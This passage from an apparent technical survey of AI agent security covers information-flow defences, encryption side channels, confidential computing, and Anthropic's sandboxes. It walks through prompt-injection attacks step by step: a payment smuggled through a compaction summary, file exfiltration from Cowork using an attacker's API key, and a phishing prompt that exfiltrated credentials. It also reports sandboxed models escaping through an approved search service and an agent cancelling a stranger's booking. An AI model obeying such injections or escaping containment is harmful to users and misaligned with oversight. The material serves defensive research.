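Compaction matters most for defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues studied Progent, which normally writes its rules once per session. With fixed rules, the agent completed only 12% of the user's later tasks, so they had Progent write new rules for each request, which raised this to 68%. The change also gave attackers an opening:

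1. A user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March.
2. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent refuses the payment, because the user's question doesn't call for any transfers.
3. The harness compacts the conversation, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work.
4. At the next request, Progent reads the summary as the user's words and writes a rule that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

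A better summariser only partly solves this. Leading models often marked injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false data. In one test, the user named a payee, an attacker's notice then gave a different account number as plain information, and the user asked to pay the rent. Rules based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, but rules based on a leading model's summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another.

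Fei and colleagues proved that this limit applies to any system that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If an attacker copies the format of real records perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system must accept forged records as often as real ones. An injected instruction is easier to spot, because legitimate records don't normally contain commands to the model.

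Their solution gives the permission system the user's original messages, while the agent still reads the summary. The harness attaches an authentication code to each user message when it arrives, and copies the messages unchanged through every compaction. Before Progent writes new rules, a gate checks that the messages are genuine, complete and in order. If any check fails, the agent may not call any tools. In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs, no attacker's action succeeded, and the gate also withstood eight adaptive attacks. It cannot help when the user leaves the choice to a document. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account an invoice gives, someone has to authenticate the invoice.

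### Leaks through the choice of action

An agent can reveal a secret through its actions without writing it down. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, showed this without any prompt injection. An attacker shares a page that mixes true and false claims about someone and asks that person's assistant to clean it up. The attacker learns which claims are true because the assistant refuses to delete them. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7% of the private information leaked this way despite a defence that had a model judge privacy. None leaked with their defence, FlowSeal, which checks every write and share outside the agent's conversation.

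In a program, the same kind of leak can look like this:

```
if balance > 10000:
    send_message(to=stranger, body="hello")
```

The word "hello" is public, so a check of the message's label lets it through. But the stranger learns that the balance is over 10,000. This is one of Denning's implicit flows. Garby, Gordon and Sands point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026) that FIDES deliberately leaves such flows out of its secrecy guarantee. This keeps an agent usable, but someone reviewing a run cannot tell an acceptable release from a real leak.

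Their alternative is the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. It keeps a program-counter label, which combines the labels of all the conditions that led to the current step. Inside the branch above, this label is "secret" because the balance is secret. Everything the program produces there is also labelled secret, so a policy that accepts only public data would block the message.

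Conversations with a model need the same protection. Suppose a program tells a model that x is false, sends a second message saying "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. LLMbda stops the program at the second message, because a decision that depends on a secret must not change a public conversation. Labeling the conversation secret at that point would fail, as in Fenton's program, because a run that skips the message leaves the conversation public.

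Garby and colleagues found this mistake in CaMeL's interpreter, where a variable in a skipped branch keeps its public label. They found a second leak in the ordinary Python code around the interpreter. That code retries after a policy blocks a run. Each blocked run can reveal one bit of a secret, so unlimited retries can reveal all of it.

They proved a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including agents that write and run their own code. It has to allow for models that answer randomly and for runs that never finish. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer may not see. If both always finish, the observer must see every possible result with the same probability from either one. Otherwise, the difference has a limit:

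Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here Δ is the statistical distance between what the observer sees in the two cases, and d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the program does not finish. A run that does not finish can therefore reveal information. The proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The proofs apply directly to the interpreter that calls the model, which is also written in Lean.

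On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Noninterference requires that nothing an observer sees depend on a secret, which is too strict for many useful agents. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker could request one and learn her calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it does what she wants. Declassification can allow the assistant to share the calendar, but someone has to write a release policy for each task.

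Dongol proposes a different standard in PlanTERS, a framework for agents that write a fixed plan before reading anything untrusted. It pairs each agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor checking its tool calls. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content.

An agent leaks a pair of secrets if some attacker input makes its visible behavior depend on which of the two it holds. The agent is relatively secure if it leaks only pairs that the reference agent also leaks. The attacker may need a different email to get the same information from the reference agent.

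If an attacker sends Alice's assistant an email containing the line "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, it is still relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. If the assistant also has a private reset code and obeys an injection asking it to include the code in its reply, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

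The standard can be too lenient. Suppose the plan lets the attacker guess a secret and learn only whether the guess is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. With the reference agent, the attacker could tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them, so the real agent counts as relatively secure. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rules out this example by requiring that the reference agent's inputs not depend on the secrets.

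### The fence theorem

Dongol's main result concerns a fence, a monitor that takes tools away from an agent when it first reads untrusted content. In the attack on Alice's email assistant, the fence would remove the fetch tool as the assistant opened the stranger's email. The model could still try to send her account number, but the monitor would refuse. The theorem states that a fence makes any plan relatively secure if these conditions hold:

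- The fence removes every tool that an injection could call, and never gives any of them back.
- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The moments when the model obeys are fixed in advance, so they do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that go through, but not their timing or any refusals.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Whenever the real agent tries an injected call, the monitor blocks it and the reference agent waits, so the attacker sees the same thing in both runs. For agents that may run forever, the model must also eventually stop following injections.

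The fence has to close early enough. Dongol compares three plans for an agent that holds a sending tool and closes the fence itself, with a lock command:

| Plan | When it locks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | After reading the email and then a secret | An injection can send the secret |
| Middle fence | After the email, before the secret | An injection can send private data already in memory |
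| Early fence | Before the email | Secure under the one-call model |

Reopening the fence to return the agent's tools is also risky. A new session can do this safely if it clears everything the model kept from untrusted content. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app violated this condition because the app loaded the attacker's instruction from long-term memory into each new conversation. Dongol shows that a model of that agent becomes relatively secure when it treats the memory as untrusted content, so that loading the memory closes the fence.

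Dongol also shows that if Alice approves one use of the sending tool, an injected call can use up her approval and send private data before her own reply goes out. Approving the exact message prevents this. An attacker who can time the replies could still learn whether the private data equals the message she approved, because the injected copy would then go out slightly earlier.

### What the proofs leave out

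Relative security is about leaks, so the theorem does not rule out an injection that deletes Alice's files or pays the wrong person without revealing anything. Relative security also does not require the system to be useful. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, and an assistant that loses its sending tool after reading an email cannot reply to it.

PlanTERS does not cover side channels, systems with several agents, planners that write the wrong plan, or tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as in FIDES, because they have no fixed plan to give to a reference agent.

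Relative security is not compositional. Alice's email assistant is secure with only the inbox tool or only the fetch tool, but it leaks with both. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. If the plan sends the attacker a secret by design, an injection that reveals the same secret through the fetch tool tells the attacker nothing new. Without the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the injection counts as a leak even though the attacker learns no more than before.

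### Labels for tools that came without them

The proofs assume that the monitor has a description of what each tool does, but most real tools come without labels. One solution is to label whole tools instead of individual pieces of data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway between an agent and the tools it reaches through MCP. A developer or administrator labels each tool's reads and writes as high or low confidentiality. The gateway keeps one label for the session and checks each call against it.

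Ntousakis applies this to an attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository, and one issue tells the agent to copy information from the author's other repositories into the public README file. Reading the issue makes the session low, so SAMOS blocks the agent from opening a private repository. This stops the attack, but it would also stop an agent that isn't under attack from reading private code to fix a public bug. FIDES would instead allow the read and block the later write. GitHub's file tool can also open both public and private repositories, so a single label doesn't fit it. Its developers would have to make it return a label with each result or split it into two tools. The thesis demonstrates SAMOS on this one attack and does not measure how many ordinary tasks it blocks.

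*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets developers add labels gradually. It treats output from an unlabelled tool as unknown, and the agent can work with that output until a check needs the missing label. An approved procedure may then assign one, up to a preset limit. If no such procedure exists, APPA blocks the call. This avoids the weakness in Microsoft's default, which treats a file as public if someone forgot to label it.

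APPA also checks each tool call before it runs, then checks the actual result before the agent sees it. The first check includes the label APPA expects the tool's data to have. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. If the monitor checked only the label from before the call, it would find nothing confidential and let the email go out.

When APPA blocks a call, it tells the agent what could make the call acceptable. The agent might complete a required earlier step, request approval for that exact call, or have an approved program remove the sensitive parts. It can also start a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation that reads the risky data and returns only values in a fixed format to the main conversation, such as a bug report's ticket number and severity level. An injection could still make the branch return the wrong severity, so someone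 has to decide whether to trust that value.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows. It completed 87% to 91% of runs, and no attacks succeeded. Two FIDES configurations they built completed 36% to 46%, with attack success rates of 26% to 35%. However, those configurations had no rules for some Bench-Corp requirements, such as sending something exactly once or only to a specific recipient. The tests that removed some of APPA's features are more informative. With one model, completion fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without temporary branches, while attacks still failed. The researchers left out AgentDojo because leading models resist its injections even without a defence.

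In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) put the rules into a programming language instead. In their approach, LBAC, the model writes a program in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it can have outside itself. The developer specifies the type the program must have. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if it doesn't match and sends the error back to the model, which tries again.

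Suppose an agent has to compile a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer creates a type called `Trusted Bib`, which only the DBLP download function can produce, and a file-writing function that accepts nothing else. The model can sort and filter the entries, but a program that writes an invented entry to the file will fail the type check.

LBAC can enforce both capabilities and labels this way. To open a file, a program needs a `Path`, an unforgeable token for one directory and everything in it. This is a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense. The program can narrow the token to a single file, but it cannot turn ordinary text such as `/etc/passwd` into a token. For labels, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. Capabilities can then limit which files an agent opens, and labels can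 limit where the contents go.

An agent's program can also start other agents, which must follow the same rules as the first agent or stricter ones, because the type checker covers their programs too. Zhou and colleagues report that LBAC completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. LBAC's guarantee depends on the developer writing the entire application in the typed language, including the code that handles retries, where Garby and colleagues found one of CaMeL's leaks.

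## Encryption around language models, and what it leaves exposed

Encryption limits who can read data, while the labels in FIDES and the type checker in LBAC limit what an agent can do with data it has already read. Encryption works well against outsiders, but an agent cannot summarise Alice's mail until something has decrypted it.

Encryption at rest protects stored data. A thief who steals a disk from Alice's mail provider cannot read her mail without the key. Encryption in transit protects data on a network, usually through a standard called TLS (Transport Layer Security). McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe three stages of a TLS connection:

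1. The two computers agree on encryption methods, and the server usually presents a certificate that confirms which site it belongs to.
2. They use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key that an eavesdropper cannot work out.
3. They encrypt everything else they send with that key.

Each encrypted message also carries an authentication code, a short value computed from the message and the key. If someone changes the message in transit, the code no longer matches and the recipient rejects the message.

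### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked which protections belong in a network and which belong in the applications that use it. They argued that a network cannot fully provide some functions, because only the applications at the two ends have the information those functions require.

One of their examples comes from MIT, where a network checked data for errors each time it travelled from one gateway computer to the next. Programmers assumed that this made file transfers reliable, but nothing protected the data while inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes and damaged some of an operating system's source files, although every check between gateways had passed. The owners had to compare their files with old printouts to find the errors. If the receiving program had checked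 each complete file against the original, it would have caught the damage wherever it occurred.

Saltzer and colleagues made three similar points about letting the network encrypt data. Users have to trust the network with the keys. The data is readable again once it reaches the destination computer, before the right application receives it. And the application still has to check that a message is authentic.

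Suppose every connection in the attack on Alice's assistant uses TLS. The attacker's email arrives unaltered, and its sender address is genuine. When the assistant obeys the hidden line, the fetch tool connects to the attacker's server, confirms the server's identity from its certificate, and sends the account number over the encrypted connection. The number reaches the attacker intact, and encryption hides it from everyone on the route, including any network filter that might have recognised it.

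Saltzer and colleagues did see one use for automatic encryption by the network, to stop a misbehaving program from sending readable data to outsiders. This works if only approved computers have the key. But TLS sets up a new key with any server the assistant contacts.

The end-to-end argument leaves the final check to the application. In an agent, that check belongs in the reference monitor around the model.

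### Signed messages between agents

A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The sender creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

Suppose Alice again splits her assistant into a mail reader and an agent with the fetch tool, and the fetch agent accepts only messages signed by the mail reader. An attacker who cannot forge that signature can still hide an instruction in an email, which the mail reader then copies into a summary and signs. The signature is valid because the mail reader did send the summary, but it does not make the instruction safe to follow.

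Fei and colleagues' authentication codes, which protect the user's messages during compaction, avoid this problem because they mark words written by the user, who has the authority to give instructions. The first agent's signature shows only who passed the words on. Signing the text's information-flow labels as well would let the second agent see that part of the summary came from a stranger, provided the first agent's platform had labelled it correctly.

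Signed messages also need a date or serial number. Without one, an attacker who has a copy of a genuine payment request can send it again, and the signature will still be valid.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

TLS hides what a message says but not its size or when it was sent. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, and encryption adds a fixed amount to each piece:

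size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + constant

An eavesdropper can therefore work out the length of each piece. This is a side channel, a leak through something other than the content. Unlike Lampson's covert channels, it doesn't require a program inside the system to signal on purpose.

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether the sizes and timings of encrypted traffic are enough to reveal the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 versions of the question and putting each version to each model 100 times. They also asked each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the recorded traffic to pick out the money-laundering conversations, then tested them on 20 versions of the question kept out of the training data.

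They then projected the results to a case where an eavesdropper sees 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected attack finds a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms, and for eight of those it finds half.

The projection of no false alarms is much less certain than the finding that traffic reveals the topic. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 10,000 could easily raise no false alarms in a test of this size. If it also found a fifth of the real cases, only one in six of its alarms would be correct at the projected ratio. McDonald and Bar Or also urge caution about these figures, though they expect attackers with more training data to do better.

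They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, where the fixes worked unusually badly. The scores below combine the share of target conversations the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text of varying length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
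| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. Adding fake packets does not slow the answer but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added protections by November 2025, while some other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same research, this reduced the attack on its Azure service enough that it is no longer a practical risk.

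### Protecting data from the computer that runs the model

TLS protects a prompt only as far as the provider's servers. The model then needs the unencrypted text, because it turns each token into numbers and calculates with them. The user therefore has to trust the provider and everyone who can get into its machines. In a cloud data centre, this includes whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical computer into virtual machines and can normally read the memory of all of them.

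Confidential computing reduces the number of parties she has to trust by running the software in a protected part of the hardware, often called an enclave. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain the version made by the chip company AMD, which protects a whole virtual machine. A typical service uses it like this:

1. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine. The chip encrypts the machine's data before it goes to main memory, so the hypervisor sees only encrypted data. Other hardware checks detect attempts to change that data or replace it with an older copy.
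2. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it.
3. The security processor signs a report containing this fingerprint, with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of software it accepts. This step is remote attestation.
4. If the checks succeed, the user's device agrees on an encryption key with the virtual machine, or releases keys that the machine needs to read stored data.

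WhatsApp uses this technology for features such as summaries of unread messages. It normally encrypts messages between users' phones so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, and an ordinary AI service would give up that protection. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, describes what happens when a user requests a summary:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
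2. The phone connects through another company's relay, which hides its network address from Meta. Meta's system then chooses a machine without knowing who is asking, so an attacker cannot direct one particular person to a compromised machine.
3. The machine sends its attestation report. The phone checks the software's fingerprint against a log kept by an outside company, currently Cloudflare, so that Meta cannot secretly substitute different software.
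4. The phone and the machine agree on a temporary key, and the phone sends the messages encrypted with it.
5. The model writes the summary. The machine encrypts it for the phone and keeps no access to the messages after the session.

The connections between these parts caused many of the problems that outside reviewers found. Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them serious. The attestation process did not guarantee that reports were recent. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models can produce their own attestation reports, but the model servers did not verify them. Meta now says that the virtual machine checks the GPU's report at startup and shuts down if the check fails. It also acknowledges that its current hardware does not encrypt data in the GPU's memory or on the links between GPUs, and that it relies partly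 on how hard the memory and links are to tap.

### When the hardware fails, or works as designed

Attestation is reliable only if the secret in the chip stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted this secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone. Anyone who controls the host computer and repeats the attack can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including a fully updated one. A user's device would accept these reports and could send private data to a machine with no working protection.

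Newer chips have been vulnerable to physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that researchers used to extract keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases on fully updated machines, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker has to install a device between the computer's memory and its slot, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack. However, the cloud company usually controls the guards as well as the hypervisor. As Asad and colleagues acknowledge, users then have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware, even though the design assumes that its hypervisor is hostile.

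Apple has tried to depend less on any one chip maker. Its Private Cloud Compute service, which runs AI requests too demanding for a phone, first ran only on Apple's own hardware but now also runs on Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that components that could leak user data need attestation based on at least two independent suppliers, so stealing one supplier's secret would not be enough to forge the whole attestation. Apple also publishes the software for inspection and does not rely on confidential computing alone to keep out people with privileged access.

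Even flawless hardware would not stop the attack on Alice. Attestation identifies the software running but, as Asad and colleagues point out, does not show that the software behaves well. If Alice's assistant ran in an enclave, the attestation report would correctly identify it, but the assistant would still read the attacker's email and send out her account number.

### Computing on text that stays encrypted

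Fully homomorphic encryption would let a provider run a model without seeing the prompt. The user's device encrypts the input, the server calculates with the encrypted numbers, and only the device can decrypt the result.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, explain why running a language model on encrypted data is slow. The usual scheme can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but it cannot directly compute several other functions that a model needs, so engineers have to approximate those with long series of additions and multiplications. The encrypted numbers can also go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh them, a step that itself takes a long time.

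Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards, on a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a prompt of the same length much faster. Neither result includes writing an answer, which *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) measured separately.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
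| Fan and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt | One Nvidia H100 GPU | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Process a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Write one token of the answer | GPU | Just under 100 seconds |

At the speed in the last row, a 200-token answer would take about five and a half hours. An agent that makes many model calls for each task would take far longer, so homomorphic encryption is still far from practical for large models, though it is improving quickly.

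Even if it were faster, Fan and colleagues' system would not protect against a server that deliberately departs from the agreed procedure, because they assume that the server follows it. The length of the prompt would also stay public.

Processing encrypted text on the server would also not protect Alice's account number from the email. The server would process the attacker's line with the rest of the encrypted text and return an encrypted tool call, which Alice's device would decrypt and carry out. The server could not check the call against a policy without being able to read it, so the reference monitor would have to run on her device.

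## 2025 and 2026: sandboxes in shipped products, and whether layers add up

A reference monitor on Alice's device is no use if her agent can bypass it, for example by running a command that opens its own network connection. The sandbox is meant to block such routes. By 2026, companies were selling agents that ran inside sandboxes, and some had begun to report what went wrong.

One of the most detailed accounts is Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article about agents that use its Claude models. Willison (2026), who often complains that companies document their sandboxes too thinly to judge, welcomed it. However, Anthropic is describing its own products, mostly with its own data.

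The article distinguishes how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. A sandbox limits that damage. Better models make failures rarer, but people then give agents more access, so each failure can do more harm.

### Three ways to contain an agent

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A container gives a program its own files and processes without giving it a whole machine. Anthropic uses gVisor, which places an extra kernel (the core of an operating system) between the program and the server's own kernel. Each session gets fresh files, which are deleted afterwards. The code does not run on the user's computer, so it cannot reach the passwords and keys stored there. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers, and its customers from one another. The drawbacks are that the container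 takes time to start and the agent is less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's files.

Claude Code works on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox that uses operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command in this sandbox can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. A proxy outside the sandbox relays network traffic, but only to approved domains.

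This sandbox adds little delay, but commands can read the developer's credentials, which are on the same disk, unless someone has excluded their folder. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can get a command to run without it. Users have to understand shell commands to judge the requests they see.

The cloud version keeps real credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the agent's code holds only a limited credential for a proxy. When the agent sends code to GitHub, the proxy checks that the code is going to the right branch of the project, then attaches the real GitHub credential.

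Claude Cowork is for office workers, who should not be expected to judge shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel, files and processes. The user chooses a folder to share with the virtual machine and can make that folder read-only or forbid deletions. The virtual machine can access nothing else on the computer except Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a single-session token with fewer rights.

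Cowork has to start a virtual machine, and a company's security software cannot monitor activity inside it. In the first version, the agent's loop also ran there, so any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside and considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. Anthropic also moved out the locally installed MCP tools. These now run like any other software on the user's computer, so the virtual machine does not confine everything the agent can do.

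### How carefully people approve

Anthropic built the Claude Code sandbox partly because approval prompts were not working. Users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as they saw more. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested attention directly, using a coding exercise with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

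The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces approval prompts. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues' comparison of FIDES and Prudentia assumed that a person would stop every injected action, and very few of these testers came close to doing so.

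Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file in a shared project with a command to run at startup. Claude Code read the file and ran the command before displaying the prompt to trust the folder, so even an attentive user had no chance to refuse. Claude Code now reads such files only after the user has answered the prompt.

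### An attack in the user's own words

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested whether an attacker could use an employee to deliver the injection. The researcher emailed the employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude Code to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

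The runs show that this one prompt worked reliably, but they don't measure how often phishing succeeds in general. They do expose a gap in defences that look for actions the user did not request, because here the user requested the action. CaMeL and FIDES have the same gap, since both treat the user's request as trusted. The sandbox's rules apply regardless of who made the request, so a network rule can block the outgoing message and a file rule can block access to the credentials.

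The exercise also created a new risk when researchers shared the working prompt on Slack, which some of the company's own agents read. When the researchers realised this, they added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Files that left through an approved domain

Rules about what may leave a sandbox over the network are called egress controls. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, a security company showed how to get files past them. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the attack:

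1. A user shares a folder of confidential property documents with Cowork.
2. The user uploads a document found online, which claims to contain instructions for analysing property. Hidden in tiny white letters are an injection and an API key, a code that gives access to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of the document.
4. Claude follows the hidden text and runs a command that uploads the largest file to Anthropic's storage service, using the attacker's key.
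5. The egress proxy sees a request to api.anthropic.com. This domain is on the approved list because Cowork cannot work without it, so the proxy lets the request through.
6. The file arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork never asked for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

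Every sandbox rule held. The code stayed inside the virtual machine, read only a folder the user had shared, and contacted only an approved server. The failure was in what the approval meant. Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations, and now suggests thinking of each entry as a grant of a capability. An entry names a server, but a server can do many things, for any account whose key comes with the request:

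authority from one entry = every function of the server × every account the agent has a key for

Cowork needed to send requests to the model on its user's behalf, and an entry in the proxy's allowlist permitted this. Once Cowork read a document containing an attacker's key, the same entry also let it upload files to the attacker's account. The key was also a capability, which the attacker had shared deliberately. The proxy approved the upload without checking whose authority it used, as the operating system did in the story of the confused deputy.

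Anthropic's solution is a second proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those with the machine's own session token. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. However, running the proxy inside the virtual machine puts it closer to the code it restricts, which makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof.

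According to Anthropic's documentation, the standard proxy in Claude Code checks only the name of the requested server and does not decrypt traffic. It therefore cannot detect whether a request to an approved site downloads a public file or uploads a private one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's tools for searching the web and fetching pages bypass egress controls. A list of approved domains would not by itself stop the attack on Alice, in which the account number was sent out in the address of a fetched page.

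Models can find such routes without an attacker's help. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports tests in which sandboxed models could connect only to the service that ran them, but some used that service's web search to reach the rest of the internet (CoSAI, 2026). OpenAI's isolated agents also got out through a server they had permission to use.

### The right endpoint and the wrong booking

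Approving individual functions instead of whole servers would have stopped the upload, but it can still leave an agent with too much authority. CoSAI gives the example of a consumer agent, built on Claude, that was booking a gym class for its user in Australia. The agent had legitimate access to the gym booking system's function for cancelling reservations. It discovered that the system never checked whose reservation was being cancelled, and the agent cancelled a stranger's.

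The agent did not escape from anything, and no one had attacked it. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach the endpoint. These two rules show what was missing:

```
allow cancel(booking)
allow cancel(booking) if booking.owner == user
```

Only the first permits the stranger's cancellation. CoSAI recommends that every permission specify who is acting, what they may do, to which resource and under what conditions. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent should get the same authority as the first or less, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design.

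The gym's system should have made this check regardless of which program called it. A monitor on the user's side might not have had access to records of who owned each booking. The sandbox could not have made up for the missing check, because both cancellations looked to it like the same kind of request to the same address.

### Multiplying miss rates

Companies often respond to such failures by adding another layer of defence. Suppose each of two layers misses 1% of attacks, and either can block an attack alone. The probability that both miss is:

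P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, both miss 1% × 1%, or one attack in 10,000. If the same weakness causes all their misses, the second layer misses every attack the first one missed, and 1% still get through. If half of each layer's misses come from attacks that fool both, 0.5% of all attacks get through.

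| Causes of the misses | Both layers miss one attack | At least one of 100 attacks succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.01% | 1% |
| Half shared | 0.5% | 40% |
| All shared | 1% | 63% |

The last column assumes that each attack has the same chance of success, regardless of whether the others succeeded. Even when only half the causes are shared, the protection from two layers is much closer to that of one layer than to the ideal.

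Adding a second check increases misses if the system blocks something only when both checks flag it. If each check independently misses 1% of what it should block, the system would miss about 2%.

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code, combines checks in both ways. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two main parts. A small detector, called a probe, examines what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection. A classifier, a separate language model, examines what the agent is about to do and can block it.

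The classifier has two stages. A quick first stage marks suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those. An action goes ahead if either stage accepts it. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the share of missed cases rose from 1.8% to 5.7% in a test on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

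The probe and the classifier are each meant to catch what the other misses. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests, Anthropic states that they "fail independently", arguing that they see different data. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection on a web page can manipulate the agent but can't directly reach the classifier.

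This removes one shared cause of failure, but others remain. If a user pastes in a phishing prompt, the injection does not come from a web page or file, so the probe can't detect it. The prompt also makes the harmful action look authorized to the classifier. Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request, which should help with this cause.

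To test for independence, we need to know how often two layers miss the same attack. The study of 1,053 testers allows this calculation for a different pair, a person and the auto mode classifier, because Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
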